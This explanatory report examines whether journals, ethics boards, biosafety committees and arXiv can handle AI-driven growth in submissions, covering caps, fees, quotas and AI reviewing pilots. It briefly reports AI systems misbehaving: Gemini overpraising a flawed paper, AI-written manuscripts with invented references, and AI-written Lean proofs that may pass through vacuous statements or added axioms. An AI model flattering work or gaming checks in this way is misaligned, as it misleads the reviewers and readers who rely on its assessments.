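# Can peer review, ethics boards and journals keep pace with machine-speed research output?

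## What peer review, ethics boards and biosafety committees check, and how their capacity is measured

Peer review, the best-known check on research, is the assessment of a paper by independent experts before a journal or conference accepts it. Preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review, check submissions more lightly. Ethics boards must approve research on people before it starts, and biosafety committees do the same for much laboratory work with biological hazards. All these checks depend on people reading documents, which AI systems have made much easier to write. Most of these readers are unpaid and have other jobs. Whether they can keep pace depends on what they check and how long it takes them.

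### One paper, from submission to decision

A new paper usually goes through a technical check before anyone at the journal judges the science. *Understanding the publication process*, from the nonprofit publisher PLOS, describes a typical sequence. A technical editor looks for blurry figures, missing ethics statements and incomplete author affiliations. An editor who knows the subject then decides whether the paper fits the journal and could meet its standards. If not, the editor rejects it without consulting outside experts, which is called a desk rejection.

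If the paper passes, the editor invites people who work on similar questions to review it, usually for no pay. Some decline, and the editor keeps asking until enough accept. At PLOS ONE, a large journal, most papers got two outside reviewers, who typically had ten days each, according to the 2019 version of its *Editorial and Peer Review Process*. A reviewer judges whether the work is sound and new, and sends a report with a recommendation to the editor, who makes the decision. At PLOS ONE, the editor could accept the paper, ask for a minor or major revision, or reject it. Authors asked to revise send back a new version, usually to the same editor, who may consult the reviewers again.

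A rejected paper often goes straight to another journal, where a new editor looks for new reviewers, so a single paper can use up four or six reviews before it is published. To reduce repeat reviewing, PLOS ONE lets authors transfer a rejected paper and its reports to a sister journal. Conferences, the main outlet in much of computer science, set a submission deadline, so papers arrive at about the same time. The organizers recruit a committee of reviewers in advance and assign each member several papers.

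A preprint skips nearly all of these checks. On arXiv, a server that physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use heavily, volunteer moderators with advanced degrees check that a submission belongs to its subject, has the form of a scholarly paper and contains some original research. They can move it to another category or decline it. They don't send the authors comments or check whether the result is right, so the paper is public before any independent expert has tested its claims.

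### One study plan before an ethics board

An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews a study's plan before there are any results. Its members check that the plan complies with the law, doesn't expose people to needless harm, and is ethically acceptable. In practice, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chat-IRB?*, this means weighing the risks against the expected benefits and making sure that people will agree to take part freely and with enough information.

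How closely ethics board members examine a study depends on its risk. The main US regulation, the Common Rule, covers research on people that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate, and it uses "minimal risk" as its standard. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines this as harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine medical and psychological tests.

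Take an invented study of what night shifts do to nurses' blood sugar. If the researcher only collects anonymous questionnaires from adults, the study is probably exempt, and most of the regulation does not apply to it. (Some exempt studies still need a limited look from the board, for instance when sensitive answers could identify the person who gave them.)

If she adds finger-prick blood samples from healthy volunteers, the study can get expedited review, provided it carries no more than minimal risk and fits HHS's *Categories of Research That May Be Reviewed by the Institutional Review Board*. The copy of that list in Lincoln University's *Expedited Categories 45 CFR 46.110* includes blood samples by finger stick. The board's chair, or one or more experienced members, then reviews the plan without calling a meeting. Under the procedure in Middle Tennessee State University's *Regulatory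 Requirements and Guidelines for IBRs that Review Expedited Processes*, these reviewers can approve the plan or require changes, but only the full board can reject it.

If she also wants to give half the nurses an experimental drug, the plan goes to the full board. A majority of the members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns are outside science, and a majority of those present must vote for the study. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB review of research* (2020), the board can approve the study, require changes or reject it. A federally funded study that needs approval can't begin until the institution has certified that the board approved it.

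Boards apply these categories unevenly. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point to protocols that went through full review while very similar ones were classed as expedited or exempt. The number of studies a board handled is therefore only a rough measure of how much scrutiny its members provided.

### One experiment before a biosafety committee

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, sets guidelines for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, which is genetic material that people have spliced together or built. The guidelines, *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, require every organization that does such work to have a standing institutional biosafety committee. The committee checks that the procedures, staff and facilities are adequate for the experiment. Since June 2025, organizations have had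 to post the minutes of the committee's meetings online.

Suppose a laboratory wants to make *Salmonella* bacteria glow so it can follow an infection through living mice. Under NIH instructions, the head of the laboratory first works out which section of the NIH guidelines covers the experiment, proposes a level of containment (the physical barriers and working practices that keep the bacteria in) and submits a protocol. The biosafety committee reviews all of this, and she cannot start until it approves.

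The required approval also depends on the hazard. In the tiers that MTSU (2026) summarizes, she could need approval from the NIH director as well as the committee to give the bacteria a drug resistance that they are not known to acquire naturally. For tiers below that of the glowing *Salmonella*, UC San Diego's *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* lists experiments that a laboratory registers with the committee as work begins, and others that are exempt. NIH published a draft replacement for the guidelines in August 2026.

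### Judging results and judging plans

Journals review finished results. If a result turns out to be wrong, editors can correct or retract the paper, although doctors may already have acted on the finding and later papers may have built on it. An injury to a volunteer or an infection that has escaped the laboratory cannot be undone, so ethics boards and biosafety committees have to review the work before it starts, when they have only a plan to judge.

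Authors can post a preprint for people to read while a journal reviews their paper, but researchers waiting for an ethics board cannot start their study, and the patients it might have helped cannot benefit from it.

### Capacity, delay and review depth

Capacity is the number of papers or study plans that a checkpoint can assess in a given time at a given depth. Review depth is how thoroughly someone examines one item, from a skim to re-running the analysis. Because capacity is measured at a given depth, a journal that handles twice as many papers with the same people has not doubled its capacity if each paper gets half the attention. Delay is the time from submission to decision.

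Delay is the easiest of these to observe, while depth of review is much harder to see from outside. For 2025, the Royal Society's *Publishing times* gives medians at six journals of 12 to 33 days from submission to first decision and 140 to 258 days from submission to publication. The first-decision medians cover every first decision, presumably including quick desk rejections, so papers sent to reviewers probably wait longer.

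The basic arithmetic is short:

reviewer hours needed = items × reviews per item × hours per review

In a hypothetical example, a journal receives 1,000 papers a year and its editors desk-reject 400. The other 600 get two reviews each, at five hours per review, so the journal needs 600 × 2 × 5 = 6,000 hours of reviewing. Its 300 reviewers each give 20 hours a year, which exactly meets that need.

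If submissions double to 2,000 and the editors desk-reject the same share, the journal needs 1,200 × 2 × 5 = 12,000 hours of reviewing and still has 6,000. If reviewers keep spending five hours on each review, 600 papers remain unread at the end of the first year and 1,200 at the end of the second, when a new paper faces a two-year wait. To stop the queue growing, the editors can accept reviews of two and a half hours, desk-reject 1,400 papers instead of 800, or find another 6,000 hours. The second option also reduces depth, because 600 papers that would have had ten hours of expert reading get a few minutes from one editor.

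Backlogs form before submissions reach capacity, because papers don't arrive evenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals and a single server, the average number of items waiting or in progress is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is arrivals divided by capacity. That average is 4 items at 80 percent of capacity and 19 at 95 percent, and at 100 percent it is no longer finite. These figures don't apply exactly to a journal with hundreds of reviewers, but its backlog also climbs steeply near full capacity.

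*Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (Parra, Haiduc and colleagues, 2026) reports that ASE, a large software engineering conference, reviewed 408 papers in 2020 and 1,136 in 2025. Its committee grew from 148 to 326 people, but at three reviews per paper, the load still rose from 8.27 to 10.45 papers per reviewer. The paper also cites a survey in which 88 percent of reviewers spent more than two hours on a journal paper. If a conference review takes two hours, which may well be too low, ASE needed about 2,450 hours of reviewing in 2020 and 6,800 in 2025. These totals don't show whether the 2025 reviews were as careful as those in 2020.

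The same formula applies to ethics boards, but the hours per study also depend on how many members review it. If twelve members each spend an hour on a study, the review takes twelve hours, while a single expedited reader might spend two (both figures are invented). Sorting studies by risk helps a board decide which ones to review in more depth. The University of Hawaii's *Final Revisions to the Common Rule* notes that most minimal-risk studies no longer need continuing review after their first approval, which frees more hours. Reviewer hours account for only part of a board's delay. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also blame incomplete applications, unclear letters from boards and researchers who are slow to answer them, and extra reviewers would not shorten those delays.

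### A short history of peer review

Peer review is younger than most scientists assume. The Royal Society began commissioning reports on papers in the 1830s, and its officers soon came to value them mainly as a way to avoid printing anything embarrassing. *Physical Review*, a leading physics journal, did not require outside review for all papers until the 1960s, according to the historian Melinda Baldwin's *In referees we trust?* (2017). When the journal's editor sent one of Albert Einstein's papers to a reviewer in 1936, Einstein was offended and took it elsewhere. *Nature* did not require outside review for all papers until 1973, and many other commercial journals did not consult reviewers on every paper until well into the 1970s or even the 1980s, Baldwin said in The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018).

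The change came partly because editors faced more papers, on more specialized subjects, than they could judge themselves, according to Horbach and Halffman (2018), in *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*. Baldwin puts more weight on American politics in the 1970s, when members of Congress wanted a say in which research got public money and scientists replied that only their peers could judge it.

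Neither account has much to do with catching fraud. Reviewers generally assume that authors are honest, Baldwin said in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fraud and Peer Review* (2022), and fraud mostly comes to light after publication. Her example is a paper in *Science* on changing voters' minds, which passed review and was discredited when a graduate student tried to repeat its survey. In the comments under the interview, a journal editor and a person who works in research integrity both wrote that reviewers do catch fraud, and another reader knew of a few cases that nobody had made public. The public record therefore probably understates how often reviewers catch it. Still, a reviewer who trusts the authors and spends only a few hours on a manuscript will have difficulty finding invented data.

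### Three views on publishing

Some people who want publishing to adapt to the volume of research would limit submissions, for example by capping the number per author or requiring authors to review in return. Others would have AI systems share the reviewing. A third group would publish papers before reviewing them and have universities and funders reward researchers for producing fewer. In the formula, a limit reduces the number of items and an AI reviewer reduces the human hours per review. Reviewing after publication lets readers see a paper sooner, but people still have to spend the hours reviewing it.

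Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether papers outnumber the available reviewers and whether AI is the cause. The case for limits is weaker if many more people would review for money or credit. Handing part of the work to AI systems makes sense only if they find the errors that matter. It also leaves open what the human who signs the decision must do, and how much time and information they need, for the signature to mean anything.

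## The case for limiting submissions

Until recently, the effort of writing a paper did much to limit submissions to journals. A researcher who needed months to produce a manuscript could submit only a few a year, and had good reason not to spend those months on a hopeless idea. An author using an AI system can produce a passable manuscript far more quickly, but a careful reader still needs hours to assess it. People who want to limit submissions argue that journals and preprint servers now have to impose limits themselves.

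Boboris (2026) announced arXiv's cap on submissions in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arguing that before AI there was a "practical limit" on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people far above it.

Because writing took effort, fluent, well-referenced prose also used to be a rough sign that the author knew the subject. According to an article from the research institute Data & Society, some arXiv submissions are grammatical and full of citations but meaningless, and moderators, who used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, can often spot them only by reading more carefully.

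Reviewing gets worse as the queue grows, which weakens the case for letting everyone submit and leaving reviewers to pick the best papers. *AI and Publication Commons*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, models a leading journal after AI makes writing easier. The extra submissions overload reviewers, and their reviews become less accurate. This presumably gives weak papers a better chance, which makes them more worth submitting. Each author gains from submitting, while the harm falls almost entirely on other authors, whose papers wait longer or get a hastier reading.

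Writing more papers may not lead to more publications. In Joshua Gans's summary, the economist Scott Cunningham treats academic publishing as a contest for a fixed number of places. If AI lets every researcher submit more papers, journals must reject more of them. Cunningham doubts that editors can easily tell good papers from bad ones, and expects them to raise submission fees instead.

### What arXiv did, from 2025 to 2026

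arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, by Boboris's count. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two, so growth went from about 10 percent a year to about 40 percent. The papers of September 2026 also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions. About 300 volunteers do the moderating, according to Cutts's *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (2026), so an even split would give each of them about 135 papers a month.

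Submissions have grown much faster in some fields than in others. Gault (2026), a reporter at the technology site 404 Media, writes that computer science submissions grew sixfold in two years. Avasthi (2026), a supporter of preprints who opposes the cap, gives the same figure for the artificial intelligence category alone. Avasthi's version is more plausible. If all of computer science had grown sixfold while arXiv's total only doubled, and other fields had not shrunk, computer science would have made up less than a fifth of submissions in 2024. Its share was already much larger than that.

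Smaller servers have the same trouble. Engineering Archive went from about 60 preprints a month to nearly 200, according to engrXiv's *AI slop* (2025). Cutts notes that the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, paused submissions to its general preprint server indefinitely in August 2025.

arXiv began with narrower rules. In October 2025 it stopped taking two kinds of computer science paper, review articles (which survey existing work) and position papers (which argue for an opinion), unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Moderators had previously let them in at their discretion. AI had made such papers "fast and easy to write", arXiv explained in a statement that HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes. arXiv described this as enforcing an old policy, since it had never officially accepted either kind, and said that it might do the same in other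 fields, The Decoder reported. The effect was to hand the checking of these papers to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are also short of time.

Until January 2026, a new author could submit to arXiv with just an academic email address. Now an established arXiv author has to endorse them, Gault writes. arXiv also requires an English version of every paper, partly because moderators can't judge submissions in languages they can't read, according to Physics Today.

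In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an AI system wrote. His examples, which 404 Media reported, include references to papers that don't exist and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, these authors can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed outlet has accepted.

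Because the ban targets people who have plainly done something wrong, it is the easiest of arXiv's rules to defend and probably the most laborious to apply. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud, welcomed it as a measure against paper mills, businesses that produce bad papers in bulk and sell authorship on them. Reese Richardson, who works on research integrity, pointed to an estimate that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will appear on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, Richardson said, other authors have little reason to change their habits.

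The cap that took effect on October 1, 2026 requires no such judgments. Each person can submit two papers per calendar month, across all subjects. Rejected papers count, but papers that a co-author submits do not, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user. Avasthi adds that a paper does not count if its author withdraws it before arXiv announces it. A limit of three active submissions had been in place since 2024, and moderators could already restrain heavy submitters at their discretion, so the main change is that the same monthly limit now applies to everyone.

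Dietterich explained that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, so other people's papers can wait days or weeks. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools.

### October 2026, the first month of the cap

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, a new record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At the growth rate of the previous two years, just under 3 percent a month, it would have received about 41,500. The cap therefore did not cause a large immediate fall. (arXiv announced it on the day it took effect, so a rush to beat the deadline probably did not inflate the September figure.)

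One month can't show whether the cap had a smaller effect. October has one more day than September, which alone could account for a 3 percent rise, and submissions also bunch around conference deadlines. The cap affects only a person's third and later papers in a month, and the totals don't show how many papers used to come from people who sent three or more. If those people now submit less while many others submit their first paper, the total can rise even though the cap is working as intended.

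The total is also a poor measure of whether arXiv shared its moderators' time more fairly, which was part of its aim. Better evidence would be the number of papers per submitter before and after October 1, how long an ordinary author waits, and how many papers the moderators reject. It would also help to know how often groups that used to submit through one member now submit through several.

### Submission fees

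Economics journals have charged authors to submit for many years. In *The Price of Submission*, Fourie (2026) found that 113 of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that take unsolicited papers charge a fee, including 68 percent of the top 50 and 2 percent of the bottom 50. The median fee is $143. *Econometrica*, one of the leading journals, charges members of its society $125 per paper.

A submission fee deters authors from trying journals that are unlikely to accept their papers. Suppose an author values publication in a leading journal at $10,000 and sending the paper to the next journal down at $4,000. Trying the leading journal first gives her a chance to gain the $6,000 difference. That chance is worth $1,500 to her if the probability of acceptance is 25 percent and $300 if it is 5 percent, so a $500 fee would deter her only in the second case.

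Waiting has a similar effect. If the months before a decision reduce the value of the outcome by 5 percent, the attempt is worth $1,225 at the higher chance and only $85 at the lower one, where a $100 fee would deter her. Fourie therefore counts delay as a deterrent alongside the fee, and concludes that a slow journal can control its queue with a smaller fee than a fast one. Cotton's earlier model, in *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing* (2013), allows for authors who differ in money and patience. In his model, journal quality is highest when moderate fees are combined with moderate delays. Before chatbots existed, Azar argued in *The Academic Review Process* that if journals decide faster, more people will send them weak papers. His remedies included higher fees and a duty to review in proportion to what one submits.

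The deterrent depends on authors having a fair idea of their chances, and many don't. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey of authors at one large computer science conference, where the median author put the chance of acceptance at 70 percent when the real rate was about 25 percent. An author who expects a 70 percent chance would value the attempt in the example at $4,200 and pay almost any fee now in use.

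A fee at one journal may also just move the reviewing to another. Fourie's simplest model has five journals, and half of the rejected authors try the next one each time. Each paper is then submitted 1.94 times on average, or five times if every rejected author keeps going. A fee reduces total reviewing only if it makes authors give up, try fewer journals or move to journals that ask for fewer reports. Fourie has no data on what authors do when a fee turns them away, so it is unknown whether economics fees have reduced total reviewing.

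These models mostly take reviewing capacity as given. Lawford also cites *One Prompt, One Paper*, a 2026 working paper by Lopez-Lira and Seyfi that works out the best fee and the best reviewing capacity together when AI is driving up submissions.

### Quotas per author

A quota limits how many papers each author can submit, so authors have to choose which ones to send. Lawford lists several journals that adopted or tightened such limits in 2026. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* introduced a yearly quota in July, after its submissions tripled in a year and many people sent four to six papers within a week or two. From January 2027, the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART) will allow each author three submissions a year. *The Accounting Review* allows each author eight in any 24 months.

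A quota appeals to editors because it makes authors do some of the sorting. Authors know which of their papers are best, and even those who overrate everything they write can still rank their own work. The journal doesn't have to measure quality, detect AI use or charge anyone. A study that Lawford cites found that at ICML, a large machine learning conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

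Lawford's model compares a quota with a fee that produces the same amount of reviewing. Suppose each author has ten papers, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and may submit two. The best two of ten have an average value of 0.86. If AI doubles the number of papers to twenty, the best two average 0.93, so under a quota, writing more papers raises the average value of those reviewers see, provided that the extra papers are no worse than the old ones.

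If all authors respond to money in the same way, a fee does slightly better than the quota, because an author with four excellent papers can submit all four and an author with none submits nothing. If each author has ten papers, the fee that cuts submissions to two per author on average lets through only papers worth more than 0.8, and these average 0.90.

Authors differ in how strongly a fee deters them, though, and with ten papers each, the quota does better once the standard deviation of their sensitivity to the fee reaches about 15 percent of its mean. The gap can be wider when authors have many papers to submit. If each author has eight papers and half the authors are twice as sensitive to a fee as the rest, a fee that produces as much reviewing as a quota of two papers each is so high that the more sensitive half submits nothing. The papers reviewed are then worth 0.75 on average, against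 0.83 under the quota.

The model probably overstates the benefits of quotas. It assumes that authors rank their papers correctly, and Lawford notes that if the rankings are random, a quota still reduces volume but no longer improves quality. It takes the number of authors as fixed, so it can't represent a surge in new authors. It also ignores the possibility that authors combine two papers into one, which would save a submission but give the reviewer a longer paper to read.

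Journals can also combine caps with fees. *California Management Review* introduced a submission fee in September 2026 because its existing caps had not been enough, which suggests that caps alone may not hold back a large increase in submissions.

### How authors get around the limits, and whom they hurt

arXiv's cap counts only the person who submits the paper. A group of five that wants to post ten papers a month can stay within it if each member submits two. arXiv's own guidance advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do the same. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do it as a matter of course.

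The obvious fix is to count a paper against everyone who signed it, as JPART plans to do. But then a supervisor whose six students each have a paper ready has to choose which three can go to the journal that year, and researchers have a reason to work with fewer people. Some quota formulas try to allow for this by adjusting how co-authored papers count. arXiv's endorsement rule may also help a little, because a paper mill has to find someone to vouch for each new account, although it can still use the accounts it already has. The cap should stop one person with a chatbot from posting a paper a day, but it will do much less against an organized group.

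Submission fees hurt people with little money. Fourie cites accounting and finance research which found that fees leave less-resourced authors with fewer journals to try, and Lawford's result on authors whom a fee shuts out strengthens this concern. Journals can reduce the harm with waivers. Fourie found 88 that offer one to authors in low-income countries, but only 18 with a student rate. Munger, in *Peer Review 2027*, favors experiments with fees and thinks journals can reduce the inequality.

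Refunding a submission fee after the decision doesn't help authors who can't pay it upfront. If a journal charged only the authors it accepts, submitting a weak paper would cost nothing unless it was accepted, and much of the deterrent would disappear. Charging all authors whatever the outcome, but letting them pay later, would keep the deterrent and help those who are short of cash when they submit, if the journal could collect the fee.

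The cap is fairly gentle on newcomers, since a student with one paper gets the same two slots a month as a famous professor. The endorsement rule is harder on them. engrXiv's moderators say that much of their junk comes from self-described independent researchers with no institution, who may not be real people, so a server has some reason to ask for a reference. But a genuine independent researcher looks the same from outside and may not know any established author. The ban also affects beginners more, because they have fewer accepted papers to fall back on. Richardson observed that in computer science and AI, a complete paper on arXiv can be an achievement in itself, so a year without access could set a doctoral student back considerably.

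The cap also restricts honest authors who happen to have several papers ready. Avasthi's examples are a laboratory with three papers after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, and anyone facing a conference deadline. Because rejected papers count toward the cap, one doubtful rejection by a moderator uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. Avasthi argues that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should act against them and leave everyone else alone.

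That is a reasonable principle, but it takes a lot of effort to apply, as the ban shows. The cap is a small burden on most researchers. It still allows 24 papers a year, plus any number that co-authors submit. The laboratory with three papers has to wait until the next month to post the third, or ask a colleague to post it. Cutts goes further and suggests that slower publication might be good for science, since publishing a paper is not the same as making progress.

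A better objection is that authors who follow arXiv's advice and send only their strongest work will leave out failed experiments, small corrections and early results, which other researchers can use and journals often don't want. Avasthi thinks preprints are meant for sharing such work. The objection weakens the case for caps on preprint servers more than the case for caps on journals, which already select what they publish.

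Avasthi mainly objects that the cap ties the pace of the scientific record to the hours volunteers can spare, when researchers with AI tools can sometimes get from a question to a result in days. She would rather arXiv used AI to check the surge in submissions that AI has helped produce. She says arXiv has promised to monitor and adjust the cap but has given no conditions for lifting it.

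## The case for having AI systems share the reviewing

Avasthi's proposal that arXiv should check submissions with AI is one version of the broader view that AI systems should share the reviewing. Caps and fees limit the queue by turning research away. On this view, review can keep pace without turning research away only if checking speeds up along with production.

AI could greatly increase reviewing capacity. In autumn 2025 AAAI, a major AI conference, used AI to review 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). At five hours per paper, one person would have needed about 115,000 hours, or more than 55 years of full-time work. Submissions had roughly doubled since the year before, and the conference had nearly tripled its committee to more than 28,000 people, which it can't keep doing.

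Much of the reviewing is also routine. One AI reviewer found that a paper gave a statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Finding such a mismatch takes more patience than expertise, and journals are short of expert time.

AI systems now screen submissions, match papers to reviewers, comment on reviewers' drafts and write reviews of their own.

### Screening submissions

Most screening programs compare a paper with some record of what already exists. To check references, a program extracts each title, searches the web for it and flags any it can't find. Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025 for papers written mainly by AI, ran such a check on all 253 complete submissions. The check flagged at least one reference in about 142 of them, according to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025).

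A flag doesn't prove that a reference is invented. Biswas and colleagues ran a commercial checker over 1,356 citations in a sample of AAAI's AI reviews, and it marked eight as uncertain and two as fake. All ten works existed, though one citation named the wrong venue. A person still has to check the flagged items, but checking ten is much quicker than checking 1,356. In *AI in Peer Review*, Dase, Colin-Arce and colleagues describe a newer tool called Sciwrite-Lint, which also looks for retracted sources and tries to check whether cited works support the claims they are cited for.

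Programs find duplicated text by measuring how much of a document overlaps with earlier ones. Dase and colleagues recount how the Institute of Physics' publishing arm did this with reviewers' reports. Among about 500,000 reports from 2020 to 2025, its tool found 89 exact duplicates and more than 750 that shared at least 80 percent of their text with another report. An editor who sees two or three reports at a time would have little chance of noticing these. Image-checking software similarly looks for the same picture, or part of one, in two places, even if someone has rotated or cropped it.

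Comparing a paper with existing work catches copying, so it helps little when an AI system writes new text or draws a new image. Invented references are easier to catch because they match no existing publication.

### Matching papers to reviewers

Computer science conferences have used software to match papers with reviewers for years. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, trace the practice to the Toronto Paper Matching system, which a large machine learning conference used in 2010 and more than 50 conferences have used since. A typical system converts the submission and each reviewer's publications into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, then ranks reviewers by how close their lists are to the submission's. China's main science funder uses a similar system for grant applications, with a reported accuracy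 of about 80 percent.

Matching papers to the right reviewers saves editors time, and a reviewer who knows the subject probably works more productively. But matching does not add reviewers, and the best match for a paper may already have ten others to read.

### Commenting on a reviewer's draft

ICLR, another large machine learning conference, tested this use of AI in a randomized trial on its 2025 submissions. Thakkar and colleagues built a system to catch three faults in reviewers' reports: vague criticism, questions the paper already answers, and unprofessional remarks. They designed it to improve the reviewer's existing points without adding new ones.

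An hour after a reviewer submitted a report, two copies of a language model each drafted suggestions for improving it. A third merged the drafts, a fourth removed anything wrong or petty, and a fifth put the result in a standard format. Automatic tests then blocked some feedback, such as comments that merely repeated the reviewer's words. Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer was free to ignore it. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with results for one Llama model, and the reviewer asked about a newer one instead.

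The researchers randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reports for feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reports that received it and 9.4 percent of those in the control group. The first figure leaves out 3,521 chosen reports that got no feedback, mostly because they were already well written. Counting those, reviewers revised at least 22 percent of the chosen reports, still more than double the control rate.

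Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reports without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89 times. All the pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so this measures the system at its best. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers with at least one chosen report and 30.8 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

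The trial is good evidence that AI feedback makes some reviews clearer. It doesn't show that AI saves time, since reviewers who revised their reports presumably spent longer on them. The system rarely corrected reviewers' misunderstandings of a paper, because it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong.

### Writing a full review

AAAI's pilot gave every paper in full review a labelled AI report, alongside at least two human reviews in the first round. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the AI reports. A program first converted each PDF to text, because the model misread some equations and tables in the original. The model then examined the paper in five stages, covering its main argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It drafted a report, criticized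 the draft and rewrote it. A second model looked for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identity, and the organizers inspected the reports it flagged. The AI reports contained no scores or recommendations, and AAAI did not replace any human reviewers.

Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members, who rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews averaged 0.67 points higher than human ones for spotting technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. They did worse on three of the nine criteria. Respondents thought AI reviews made too much of minor issues and were more likely to contain technical errors and unhelpful suggestions. Overall, 54 percent found the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not.

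These ratings probably overstate the AI's advantage. People chose whether to respond, and authors supplied 65 percent of the responses about human reviews but only 29 percent of those about AI reviews, so the two averages partly compare different people. Human reviewers also gave scores that could get a paper rejected, so disappointed authors had more reason to rate their reviews harshly. Committee members, who had less at stake, preferred the AI reviews by a smaller margin, which is probably a better estimate of the AI's advantage.

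About half of the committee members who answered thought the AI review had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. Nearly as many thought it had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find. Only 14 percent said the review changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly.

AAAI kept all its human reviewers, so the pilot can't show that AI reduces their work. The journal in the earlier example, whose submissions had doubled, needed 12,000 hours of reviewing and had 6,000. If an AI review replaces one of the two human reviews of each paper, the gap closes. If the journal keeps both human reviews and adds an AI one, the gap grows by 600 hours, assuming two reviewers and an editor each spend ten minutes reading the AI review of each of the 1,200 papers. AAAI's respondents complained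 that the AI reviews were too long. Replacing a reviewer is safe only if the AI catches what that person would have caught, which the pilot did not test.

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) describes pilots at two other conferences, STOC (a leading conference in theoretical computer science) and ICML, in which authors received comments on their papers from a Google AI tool. In these pilots, 92 percent of participants found the comments helpful, and 35 percent of authors with theory papers found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. This may be a better way to save reviewers' time, because the extra work falls on the people who want the paper published.

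### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

Agents4Science used AI reviews to choose which papers human experts would read. It required an AI system to be the main author of every paper, with people as optional co-authors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organizers accepted 48.

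This is close to what supporters of AI reviewing want, since the models removed more than two-thirds of the papers before any expert had to read them. But the models' scores differed a good deal, averaging 2.3 for GPT-5 and 4.2 for Gemini, so the number of papers that passed depended heavily on which models were on the panel. Gemini also tended to overpraise papers. It described one as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected the authors had reported only their favorable results.

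On the 79 papers that people also scored, GPT-5 and Claude differed from the human score by about one point on average, and Gemini by 2.7. No human expert reviewed the other 174, so nobody knows how many good papers the models turned away. A journal that used AI in this way could estimate this by sending a random sample of the rejected papers to human reviewers.

### What a proof checker guarantees

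Much of the checking in mathematics can be fully automated. In formal proof checking, a program such as Lean, which dates from 2013, verifies a proof step by step. Lean addresses what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck": no mathematician can personally verify every result their work relies on.

To use Lean, an author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof as computer code. For example, the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even becomes: if m = 2a and n = 2b for whole numbers a and b, then m + n = 2c for some whole number c. The proof sets c = a + b, and Lean checks that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) follows from the rules of arithmetic. A research proof has far more steps, and Lean rejects it if any of them fails.

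When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms of mathematics. The reader doesn't have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof, only a small program called the kernel, which does the final check. The kernel can have bugs, and its developers published an account of a serious one in August 2026. But Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels written in different programming languages. A mathematician can run a proof through more than one, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

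Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the paper's abstract. Suppose someone formalizes a theorem about numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so the theorem is true whatever it concludes, and Lean will accept it. In a real paper the contradiction may be hidden deep in the definitions. A person also has to check that the author hasn't added an extra assumption as an axiom. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, warns that AI-written Lean code is informative only after tests of this general kind.

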